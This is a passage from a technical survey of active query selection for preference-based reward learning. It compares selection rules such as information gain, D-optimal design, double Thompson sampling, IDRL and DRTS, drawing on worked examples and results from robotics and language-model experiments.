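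The rule goes wrong because it measures volume before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. An answer about identical clips halves the probability of every reward function, and therefore halves the volume. Rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the learner has learned nothing from the answer.

Volume removal nevertheless worked well in many robotics experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that finding the best query is hard, so the search usually stops at a pair that is only better than similar pairs, and that pair may be more informative than two identical clips. A more thorough search could therefore make the method worse by selecting identical clips. Information gain avoids this problem because identical outputs score zero, its minimum.

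### Epistemic neural networks

A language model's reward function has far too many weights to sample from directly. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and produces a different reward function for each value of the index. In the paper, ten small networks sit on top of one fixed language model, and the index selects which one to use.

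For each prompt, the language model writes 100 responses, which make 4,950 pairs. The rule they call infomax then picks the pair with the largest value of

score = variance over z of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

where z is the epistemic index. This is the variance of the choice probability. The three pairs in the worked example score 0, 0.023 and 0.152, so the rule agrees with information gain and picks Pair 3.

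Differences between the ten networks' predictions have to reflect a lack of data. Training pulls each network towards its own random starting weights, which keeps them from becoming identical. In their later system, Asghari and colleagues use 100 pairs of networks. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the answers. On familiar outputs, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the 100 predictions become similar. On unfamiliar outputs, the trained networks haven't learned to compensate, so the predictions still differ. The 100 pairs add less than 5% to the parameters of a nine-billion-parameter model.

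Asghari and colleagues give an example of what the rule selects at the start of training. The prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from food is positive or negative. Out of 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." An entropy rule could well select the first pair, since people have little reason to choose one response over the other. The variance rule also becomes less likely to select a pair once earlier answers have made its winner predictable.

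### Fisher information in the last layer

The D-optimal design in *Reviving The Classics* needs neither an ensemble nor sampling, because it works with the weights of the reward model's last layer. If x is the difference between two outputs' last-layer features and p is the predicted chance that A wins, the score of a batch is

score = det( sum over the batch of p(1 − p) x xᵀ )

A varied batch of comparisons gives the information matrix a larger determinant, which means a smaller region of plausible weights. Suppose there are two features, the learner has one unit of information about each, and every new comparison adds one unit about one of them. Two comparisons about the same feature raise the determinant from 1 to 3, while one about each raises it to 4.

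As written, the score ignores earlier answers, so the learner may pay again in each round for information it already has. The researchers also test a version that adds the Fisher information of all past comparisons. For a single new comparison, this version multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)V

where V is the learner's variance for the reward difference. Ranking pairs by this quantity is the same as ranking them by the approximation ½ p(1 − p)V, so the past-aware rule is a form of information gain.

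The researchers illustrate the rules on a reward function with two peaks on a flat map. Each round selects 200 comparisons among 1,000 points. The entropy rule mostly compares points with similar rewards. D-optimal design chooses a varied set of points and uses many anchors, often comparing several points with the same anchor. The researchers see the D-optimal selection as a balance between exploring the map and making informative comparisons.

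### What the rules choose late in training

Suppose a well-trained reward model has two candidate comparisons left. The first is nearly a tie, with an average reward difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is more uncertain, with an average difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives approximate scores, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

| Rule | Close call | Unsettled pair | Choice |
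|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 1.00 bits | 0.85 bits | Close call |
| Volume removal (expected) | 0.50 | 0.40 | Close call |
| Vote disagreement | 0.25 | 0.02 | Close call |
| Information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.035 bits | Unsettled pair |
| Variance of the choice probability | 0.0006 | 0.01 | Unsettled pair |
| Past-aware Fisher information, p(1 − p)V | 0.0025 | 0.049 | Unsettled pair |

The unsettled pair carries about 20 times as much information, but three of the six rules don't select it. Vote disagreement fails even though it uses an ensemble, because it doesn't account for how confident the members are.

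If the learner only needs to know which output wins, comparing two outputs with similar rewards can be the better choice. Zhao and Jun point out that D-optimal design, and a related rule that minimises the largest uncertainty of any pair, depend on how wide the range of plausible reward differences is but not on whether it includes zero. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner of that pair is hardly in doubt. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty by the size of the difference, which gives 0.33 for the first pair and 2 for the second, and choose comparisons that reduce the largest ratio.

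Late in training, the ratio can lead a program to keep asking about the same pair. If people like two outputs equally, the difference is zero and no number of answers will bring the ratio down. Zhao and Jun rule this out in their theory by assuming that every pair has a winner. Real pools contain near-duplicates, so a program would need some limit on how often it asks about each pair.

### Double Thompson sampling

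Double Thompson sampling picks two outputs that each have some chance of being the best. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, the program draws a reward function at random from the epistemic neural network and takes the response that function scores highest. It then draws another reward function and does the same. If the two responses are identical, it draws again, up to 30 times. If they still match, it picks the second response at random.

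Double Thompson sampling uses the model's uncertainty to find good outputs rather than to learn the reward function everywhere. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that infomax kept seeking information about responses that earlier answers had already shown to be poor.

Double Thompson sampling changes abruptly once all ten networks rank the same response highest. When only nine do, about 96% of queries compare that response with the tenth network's top-ranked response, because 30 extra draws almost always include the tenth network. Once all ten do, every query compares the top-ranked response with a random one. Most of those answers will be predictable, unless the other responses are nearly as good.

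### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

When all the reward functions share a mistake, rules based on disagreement give a low score to the pair that would correct it, so the learner never selects that pair. The same can happen with D-optimal design. If the model wrongly predicts a 99.9% preference, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, and the pair appears to carry almost no information.

Shared features are a likely source of such mistakes. In the 2024 system, all ten networks score a response using the same features, which come from a language model whose weights never change. Suppose these features do not record whether a citation is real. Each network then gives the same score to two replies that differ only in this respect, so the networks' disagreement about which is better is zero, even though the system has not learned how much people care about the difference. *Reviving The Classics* acknowledges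 a similar limit, since its method works only if the last-layer features are informative.

The later system by Asghari and colleagues trains the underlying language model on the answers, but the 100 pairs of networks that estimate uncertainty don't affect that model. The researchers list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

A small ensemble's variance estimates also contain random errors. If ten networks estimated the variance for each of 1,000 equally uncertain pairs, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest estimate would typically be about three times the true value. The learner would pick that pair by chance. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that larger ensembles improved double Thompson sampling, but that beyond a certain size, adding networks helped only slightly.

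Ordinary prediction loss cannot show whether an uncertainty estimate is good, because it tests one answer at a time. Suppose two models both predict a 50% chance that an annotator picks A over B. In the first, the 50% reflects human noise, so the predicted chance that two independent annotators both pick A is 25%. In the second, it reflects uncertainty about which option people strongly prefer, so the predicted chance that both pick A is about 49%. Testing several answers together can distinguish the two models, even though their loss on single answers is the same.

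Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their epistemic neural network with an ordinary reward model after training on 40,000 queries. The two had similar losses when predicting single answers, but the epistemic network did much better at predicting several answers jointly. They describe this as a sanity check. The annotator was simulated, so the result does not show how accurate the uncertainty estimates would be with people.

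For one prompt, the simulated annotator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. The epistemic network's prediction sometimes fell below 50%, but its range of uncertainty still extended above 50%, and further queries corrected the prediction. A method that used a single reward model and favoured responses with high predicted rewards still had the wrong preference after 40,000 queries. One prompt is weak evidence, but it shows how tracking uncertainty can help correct a wrong prediction.

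### Choosing a batch

Updating the model after every answer keeps the annotator waiting. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier robotics study complained that a method that generated questions one at a time was slow. Generating questions in batches reduces the wait and lets several people answer at once.

Each pair is scored as if it were the only question the learner will ask. If a pair scores highly, so do its near-copies, and the top of the ranking fills with versions of the same question. The scores for four copies of the plate-carrying robot's first question would add up to 2.12 bits, but the four answers together would provide only 0.92 bits.

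Finding the best batch exactly is hopeless for all but tiny pools. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 queries from 200, and the information in each batch depends on 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Biyik and colleagues therefore keep the 200 highest-scoring queries and use shortcuts to select a varied batch from them:

- Medoid selection sorts the queries into as many clusters as the batch has places and takes the most central query from each.
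- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with queries on the outer edge of the set, which tend to lie further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the batch is the right size.
- A determinantal point process gives every possible batch a probability that rises with both the scores and the differences between the queries.

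The last method worked best in their simulations. It builds a table of numbers with one row and one column per query. In its simplest form, the entry for queries i and j is

L(i, j) = q(i) × S(i, j) × q(j)

where q is a query's information gain and S is a similarity between 0 and 1. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of its part of the table, which for two queries is q(1)² q(2)² (1 − S²). Two near-copies that each score 0.5 bits, with a similarity of 0.9, get 0.012. A 0.5-bit query and a quite different 0.3-bit query, with a similarity of 0.2, get 0.022, so the method prefers the more varied batch despite its lower total score. Finding the most probable batch is also intractable, so the program adds one query at a time.

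The similarity measure compares the feature differences of two queries, and a feature difference changes sign when A and B swap places. A comparison and its reversed copy can therefore look very different, so a program has to remove such copies separately. The determinant in D-optimal design avoids this problem because x xᵀ is the same for a feature difference x and for −x.

D-optimal design scores a batch as a whole, but searching all possible batches is again too slow. *Reviving The Classics* instead starts with the entire pool, calculates how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and selects the pairs with the largest effect. This takes one calculation per pair. However, two identical pairs have identical effects, so the shortcut can still select both. D-optimal design gave better results with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, as expected if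 large batches contain some repetition.

### Generating new comparisons

A selection rule can only choose the best comparison in its pool. If every fast clip in the pool also passes close to an obstacle, no pair will show whether the user likes speed or dislikes distance from obstacles. In query synthesis, the learner generates its own outputs, so it could make a fast clip that stays well clear of obstacles.

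Theory suggests that being free to choose any pair can help a learner a great deal. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) finds that learning from randomly drawn pairs is generally hard when answers are noisy, but proves that it can be done efficiently if the learner constructs the pairs itself. The paper also mentions a common objection that people may be unable to make sense of artificial pairs.

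For each question, early robotics methods searched over the starting state and every action in both clips. With an arm that takes seven motor commands per step and clips of 20 steps, each search covered 280 numbers plus the starting state. Biyik and colleagues describe these methods as extremely slow, which is why many later ones search a pool of candidates instead.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, avoid most of the search by working out what the best question looks like. They represent the user's ideal as an unknown point in a space of features, and assume that the user prefers whichever option is closer to it. The learner's uncertainty about that point roughly follows a bell curve. The two terms of information gain then determine the pair:

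- The learner is most uncertain about the answer when the midpoint between the options is its best estimate of the ideal.
- The user answers most reliably when the options differ in the direction in which the learner is most uncertain.
- A one-dimensional search finds the distance between the options.

The last step matters because, in their model, people struggle with options that are either nearly identical or so different that they have little in common. If D(A) and D(B) are the distances from the user's ideal to each option, the chance of preferring A is

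σ( (D(B)² − D(A)²) / (s √(D(A)⁴ + D(B)⁴)) )

where s sets the amount of noise. In one dimension, answers are most reliable when each option is as far from the midpoint as the user's ideal is, because one option then matches the ideal exactly.

Under this formula, the probability stays the same if all the distances shrink by the same factor. For a user whose ideal speed is 8 metres per second, with s = 0.3, the model predicts about a 97% chance of choosing 8 over 2, and the same chance of choosing 8 over 7.99. The learner can therefore ask about ever smaller differences without the answers becoming noisier, which avoids the decline in information that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Real users could not see the difference between 8 and 7.99, so simulations based on this formula probably overstate how informative questions are late in training.

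Synthesis also saves computation. A pool of 500 items contains 124,750 pairs, and a full search must score each one against every sampled user. With ten features, the complexity formulas from Nadagouda and colleagues imply that generating a pair directly takes about 12,000 times less computation, ignoring constant factors.

Often the learner can only show outputs that already exist. Replacing each ideal option with its nearest available neighbour may not work, because both neighbours could lie on the same side of the estimate. Nadagouda and colleagues instead shortlist real pairs whose midpoint and difference both resemble those of the ideal pair, then calculate the exact information gain for the shortlist. In a test on Reddit summaries with one user from the dataset, shortlists of 20% and 60% of the pairs predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.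 They also tuned the controller of a simulated robot, where any setting was available. In every test, the controller tuned with synthesised pairs tracked the desired path at least as well as one tuned by searching a pool.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) generates its pairs from the controller trained so far, so they show behaviour the controller is likely to produce. However, it may miss behaviour the controller has never tried. The researchers plan to add an exploration term.

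A learner can't place a text reply at a chosen point in feature space, so the methods for language models sample 16 or 100 replies and search among those, a compromise between synthesis and a fixed pool. Another way to widen the choice is to compare replies to different prompts. In *Reviving The Classics*, this raised the number of possible comparisons per round from 22,500 to about 25 million, and learning became more efficient under every selection rule, most of all under entropy. The annotator was a reward model that scores each reply separately, so it could compare a recipe with a legal explanation as easily as two recipes, but people might find that much harder.

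## Is information about the reward what the learner should seek?

The learner should not always seek information about the reward, because some facts about a person's reward function don't affect which policy is best. An answer can therefore carry a full bit of information about the reward without improving the policy.

Suppose the plate-carrying robot can reach the table through the kitchen or the hall, and both routes cross the same carpet. The robot assigns an 80% probability to the user preferring the kitchen route and a 50% probability to the user minding wheels on the carpet. The user answers without error.

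| Query | Information gain | Chance that the robot then takes the preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet or bare floor | 1 bit | 80% |
| Kitchen route or hall route | 0.72 bits | 100% |

A rule that maximises information about the reward function asks about the carpet first, although the robot has to cross it either way.

### Asking about the difference between policies

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) built IDRL, a method that looks for answers that help choose between policies. They illustrate it with a robot that collects food on a grid and can make only four moves. The robot can ask the user to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best, and both collect the cherry and skip the pear, so ratings of the apple and the corn are enough to choose between them. A method that tries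 to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

The cancellation follows from how a policy earns its return, which is its total expected reward. If f(s) is how often a policy is expected to visit state s, and r(s) is the reward there, then

return of policy 1 − return of policy 2 = sum over s of [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] × r(s)

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out, however uncertain its reward. IDRL uses this difference in three steps:

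1. Draw several reward functions from the learner's current probabilities and train a policy for each. These are the plausibly best policies.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

If each food's reward has a variance of 1, the difference between the two routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2.

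Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against seeking information about which policy is best. The learner would need a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable. It would also waste queries on separating policies that earn nearly the same return.

A program answered all the queries in the experiments. The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner received 20 ratings of short clips. The table gives the regret, which is how far the final policy's return fell short of the return of a policy trained on the true reward.

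| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first queried clips near the starting point, then moved farther along the corridor as the policy learned to travel further. The other rules spread their queries along the whole corridor. IDRL's reward function was accurate where it mattered for the policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall. Each IDRL run took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the other rules.

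IDRL's advantage was smaller when it learned from comparisons instead of ratings. In a driving task, Lindner and colleagues found that it did only slightly better than choosing comparisons by information gain about the reward. Across eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average, but it did worse than random selection on a few tasks and took about four times as long to run. Some of its lead came from a wider pool of candidates, since it could show clips from the other policies that were plausibly the best.

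The method is designed for a single environment. If the user later moves the carpet so that only one route crosses it, the robot will need the answer to the question it skipped.

### Which differences between reward functions matter?

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave that choice to the designer, who supplies a function f(r, r′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The rule then looks for the query after which two reward functions, drawn at random from the learner's updated probabilities, will be most similar on average:

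score = sum over answers y of (average of P(y | r) P(y | r′) f(r, r′)) / P(y)

The average runs over pairs drawn from the learner's current probabilities, so the program can reuse the same samples for every candidate query.

In the plate example, let f be 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 if they don't. At the start, two randomly drawn reward functions agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The carpet query scores 0.68, because its answer leaves that agreement unchanged, and the route query scores 1. Information gain about the reward function is the special case of the rule where f is the logarithm of a reward function's updated probability.

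Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first measures whether two reward functions predict the same answers, and the second measures whether they rank behaviours in the same order. The third uses EPIC distance, an existing measure that ignores differences between reward functions that cannot affect which policy is best. The designer can compute f on the situations where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about other situations.

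Their three experiments all involved such a change of setting:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features followed a different distribution in the test.
- A simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient from comparisons of one make of arm, and the researchers tested the reward function on another make.
- A reward function for writing quality learned from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the test used a philosophy forum.

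In all three tasks, the new rule beat information gain about the parameters, by up to 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. Part of that lead probably comes from the new rule's access to examples from the test setting, which the old rule could not use. The answers were also simulated. In the Reddit task, each "user" was a random set of weights on measures such as readability and relevance, so the result is weak evidence of how real readers judge prose.

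### Asking about what the policy does now

A simpler approach is to ask only about the policy's recent behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, but many later systems store the agent's old experience and draw candidate pairs from all of it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that using old experience explains why selection by ensemble disagreement often barely beats random selection, because the chosen clips may improve the reward model in states the policy no longer visits.

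They showed the problem with an agent that had to cross a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically came from areas off the current policy's path. The agent learned substantially better when clips came only from recent behaviour. The reward function it learned differed from the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly and so guided the agent more clearly. In simulated locomotion tasks, performance fell when the researchers drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full record instead.

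However, recent clips show only what the robot has been doing. If the food-collecting robot always walks to the corn, its recent clips never show the apple, so the user can't express a preference for it. IDRL is less prone to this problem because it considers policies that might be best but the robot is not yet following.

### Correcting the starting point

*Asking Smarter Questions* still selects questions by information gain but changes what the learner is uncertain about at the start. A person first demonstrates the task, and might carefully keep a knife away from the stove but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The program uses the variation in the demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected. A language model helps identify features irrelevant to the task.

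The program keeps its estimates for the features the person demonstrated well, discards its estimates for the neglected features, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so pairs that differ in them tend to give the most information. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

In simulation, the robot movements that the learner ranked highest had a true reward 13.0% higher after five queries than with standard information gain, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four queries. A rule that targeted the same features without correcting the starting estimates learned more slowly, so targeting those features does not fully explain the improvement.

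Twelve people then tested the system with ten comparisons in each of two tasks. The corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the program the true list of neglected features, so the study does not test how well the program works when that list is wrong.

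The explanations could also narrow the questions too far. When the simulated person had neglected one feature, results peaked after a few explained queries and then declined, because answers about one feature do not show how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

### Choosing pairs with an obvious winner

Some work on language models instead looks for pairs whose answer is easy to predict. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared 21 datasets that differed in the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Models tuned on datasets with larger gaps performed better, up to a gap of about 0.55 on the paper's scale, but increasing the gap further brought no additional gain.

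Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, turned this finding into two selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models write a response. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on an existing reward model, gives each response a score with an upper and a lower limit. The rules then work as follows:

- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from between its limits and takes the response with the highest. It then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest.
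- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible gap, which is the upper limit of one response minus the lower limit of the other.

Suppose four responses have scores of 4.0 ± 0.2 (A), 3.8 ± 0.2 (B), 1.0 ± 0.2 (C) and 1.5 ± 1.0 (D). The table compares the new rules with double Thompson sampling and with a version of infomax that picks the pair whose predicted preference has the widest range. The information gains are approximate, with each ± treated as an independent standard deviation.

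| Rule | Pair chosen | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | C and D | 0.13 bits |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | 0.01 bits |
| DRTS | A and C, most often | 0.003 bits |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 0.06 bits |

Infomax compares two poor responses, while double Thompson sampling compares two good ones. DRTS usually picks a pair whose winner is almost certain. DeltaUCB also favours a wide gap between the two responses, but it favours D over C because of the uncertainty about D.

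Melikidze and colleagues ran the rules on about 60,000 prompts, with a large language model as the simulated annotator. They used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to tune a policy with DPO, starting both from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gains over that model in percentage points, on the RewardBench 2 benchmark for reward models and on the average of four tests for policies. It also shows the annotator's average scores, out of 5, for the chosen and rejected responses.

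| Selection rule | Chosen / rejected | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 / 3.6 | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| Infomax | 3.7 / 3.2 | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 / 4.6 | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| DRTS | 4.8 / 2.0 | +31.2 | +12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 / 2.1 | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 4.5 / 2.9 | +10.0 | +13.7 |

Policies benefit greatly from wide gaps. The benefit held on three other collections of prompts, and the two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, beat random selection by 4.7 to 8.1 points across all four. Repeating the selection with five random seeds gave average gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection.

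The evidence is weaker for reward models. In the five repeats, the average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the gain in the single run with random selection. The researchers had tuned the rules' settings separately for reward models and policies, which may explain part of the drop. On the three other prompt collections, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 2.3 to 3.9 points, and the researchers count differences of at least 2 points as significant. DRTS beat random selection on two of the three and did slightly worse on the other.

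### What does "one-sixth of the data" mean?

Melikidze and colleagues report comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data for policies tuned with DPO. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better policies than 60,000 randomly selected ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, two-thirds of the original dataset, to match one trained on all of it.

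The figure also counts only the pairs an annotator has to judge. At 30 responses per prompt, 10,000 prompts require 300,000 responses, whereas random selection could cover 60,000 prompts with 120,000 responses. The count excludes the comparisons used to train the strong reward model that the ensemble started from. No human judged any of the pairs, so the experiment does not show how many human answers the rules would save.

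Wide gaps also require some bad responses in the pool. When the researchers restricted the pool to the 15 largest language models, the policy gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. The training method matters too. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, the gain was 16.6 points on the full randomly selected dataset and 18.1 on the DRTS dataset. That difference is no larger than the typical variation between training runs, though DRTS still reached its best result with fewer pairs.

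### Why an obvious answer can train a policy

The Qwen rule needs no annotator because it always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its labels therefore carry no information about anyone's judgment of a particular pair, yet they produced the best policy in the table.

This happens because DPO counts only what training has changed, not what the policy could already do. In effect, it starts from a 50% prediction for every pair, even when a reward model can easily predict the winner.

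Suppose the annotator prefers A with probability p. At 50%, each answer for A pulls by 0.5 in one direction and each answer for B by 0.5 in the other, so the average pull towards A is

0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

A pair with a 95% favourite gives the policy an average pull of 0.45 towards the better response, while a pair with a 55% favourite gives only 0.05. For a reward model that already predicts p correctly, the average pull is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. A pair with an obvious favourite therefore moves the policy strongly in the right direction but, on average, doesn't change the reward model. The pull on the policy also shrinks as it learns such pairs, which may be why a few thousand were enough.

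Information gain thus depends on which model's uncertainty the researcher measures. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the ensemble that selects the pairs has already learned a good deal about quality, but the new reward model has learned almost nothing about it and can also learn from obvious pairs. It still needs varied pairs, however. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the reward model trained on the Qwen pairs to the limited diversity of those pairs. A reward model could rank them all correctly just by recognising the larger model's style.

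This also helps explain the earlier result from Lin and colleagues, in which pairs with large reward differences improved the policy but left the reward model's accuracy about the same.

If a person's answer would add little information, that is therefore a good reason not to pay for it, but a poor reason to leave the pair out of training. When a reward model can predict an answer with 99% confidence, a developer can usually use its prediction as the label and save the human answers for pairs where the winner is in doubt and the policy's behaviour depends on it. People should still check a sample of the confident labels in case some are wrong.

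## Does active selection beat random selection in robotics and simulated control?

Active selection beats random selection most clearly when the reward function depends on only a few features. Results with neural reward models are mixed, and in one recent comparison, tracking uncertainty better helped more than asking better questions. Most of the evidence comes from simulated annotators. Two small studies with people compared actively selected questions with random ones, and only one found a gain.

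### Rewards with a handful of weights

For *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues tested selection by information gain on four simulated tasks:

- a simple mathematical system whose state responds linearly to its controls
- a car driving near another car
- a robot that knocks a falling capsule into baskets
- a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, reaching for an object among obstacles

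The reward was a weighted sum of features, with four features in each of the last three tasks. For the car, these were its distance from the centre of a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The researchers drew 100 sets of true weights at random and simulated an annotator for each. The learner chose its questions from 500,000 pairs of movements generated with random actions.

They measured progress by alignment, a score that Sadigh and colleagues had used in their 2017 work on volume removal. The program draws 100 sets of weights from the learner's current probabilities and computes

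alignment = average of cos(angle between the true weights and the sampled weights)

An alignment score of 1 means that every sample points in the same direction as the true weights, and 0 means that on average the samples are unrelated to them. Uncertainty about the weights also lowers the score, even when the samples' average direction is correct. If half the samples lie 60 degrees to one side of the true weights and half lie 60 degrees to the other, the score is 0.5.

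Information gain raised alignment faster than volume removal in all four tasks. It also did so in the three tasks where the program searched all possible actions instead of a fixed pool. However, both rules are active, so this is not a comparison with random selection, and volume removal is a weak baseline because it favours near-identical clips.

The comparison with random questions is based on wrong answers, where the simulated annotator picked the movement with the lower true reward. Information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions, so random questions did better on this measure than one of the standard active methods.

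The reduction in errors was largest in the early questions, as one would expect if later questions are closer calls.

### How hard did people find the questions?

Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for the driving and capsule tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which rule had chosen each question.

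Participants rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale, and they rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. They also said whether they could tell the two movements apart. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, and the difference between the rules was significant in both simulations.

The easier questions coincided with better learning. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched one movement optimised for each learned reward function and significantly preferred the movement for the reward learned using information gain. The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch robot because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

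The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from easier questions, because the two rules also differ in how much the reward model would learn from error-free answers to the questions they select. No one answered random questions, so the study also can't show that 15 active questions work better than 15 random ones.

### Ten people and a golfing robot

Bıyık and colleagues included random questions in their 2020 study, the first version of the mini-golf work. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, so they assumed that similar movements have similar rewards but did not fix the shape of the reward function in advance.

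The simulations used a driving task with four features and a capsule task with two. Each experiment was repeated with five true reward functions, using up to 200 questions. In both tasks, active questions produced accurate predictions significantly faster than random ones.

The choice of test set affected this result. Random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car that edges back and forth or a robot that misses the capsule, so the researchers tested the reward models on a deliberately varied set of movements. They warn that a much larger test set would contain mostly dull movements, and that random questions would then seem to do as well as active ones or better, because random questions train the model on the same kind of movement.

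Varied movements are a better test of a reward model that will be used to optimise a robot, because optimisation pushes the robot towards unusual behaviour. Typical movements would be a better test if the reward model only had to grade more recordings of the same kind.

Ten people then taught a real Fetch robot to play mini-golf. Each person gave the eight targets scores from 2 to 9 and answered 50 questions, 15 for each of three methods and five random ones for testing. They also used a nine-point scale to rate the shot that scored highest under each learned reward function.

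| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. The accuracy figures come from only 50 answers, five from each of ten people, so 74% is 37 correct predictions and 62% is 31. But the test questions were chosen at random, which should have favoured the model trained on random questions.

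The third row shows that good questions cannot make up for the wrong kind of reward model. A linear reward over speed and angle can only favour extreme shots, so it cannot make a target in the middle the best one. Even with active questions, the linear model predicted no better than a Gaussian process with random questions, and its final shots were worse.

### Neural reward models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose clips for human comparison by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them. When they removed parts of their method one at a time, they found that this selection step made performance worse on some tasks. They called the rule "a crude approximation" and suggested that future work should estimate the value of each answer instead.

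One likely weakness is that the votes of three models measure disagreement very coarsely, since they can only all agree or split two to one.

Shin and colleagues ran a larger test in 2023 with seven models, which allows four levels of disagreement. Their program chose clips from existing recordings, learned a reward function from the answers, and trained a policy offline on the same recordings, without new trial and error. The simulated annotator always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

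The researchers first had to find tasks on which the reward mattered. On many standard benchmarks, replacing every reward with the same constant barely changed the policy. With one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the policy scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with a constant. An algorithm that learns from recordings tends to imitate them, so it can perform well with a bad reward function if the recordings are good. The researchers kept five tasks on which uninformative rewards reduced performance by at least 20% on their scale.

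In the table, a policy score of 100 equals the result with the true reward and 0 equals random behaviour. The last two columns show how many percentage points more accurate the reward model was on held-out pairs with active selection than with random selection.

| Task | Policy score, random | Policy score, disagreement | Accuracy lead after 5 rounds | Accuracy lead after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
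| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

In Shin and colleagues' results, random selection beat selecting questions by disagreement by 21 points on merging traffic, although they write that disagreement won on all five tasks. The reward model trained on actively selected questions was more accurate on that task too, so higher accuracy did not guarantee a better policy.

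The policy scores are averages of only three runs. When the researchers used an average that gives most weight to the middle run, the lead on the medium maze shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8, and the lead on the running robot from 17.6 to 2.3. The kitchen percentages also make small differences look large, because the policy trained on the true reward scored only about 0.3 on the task's own scale.

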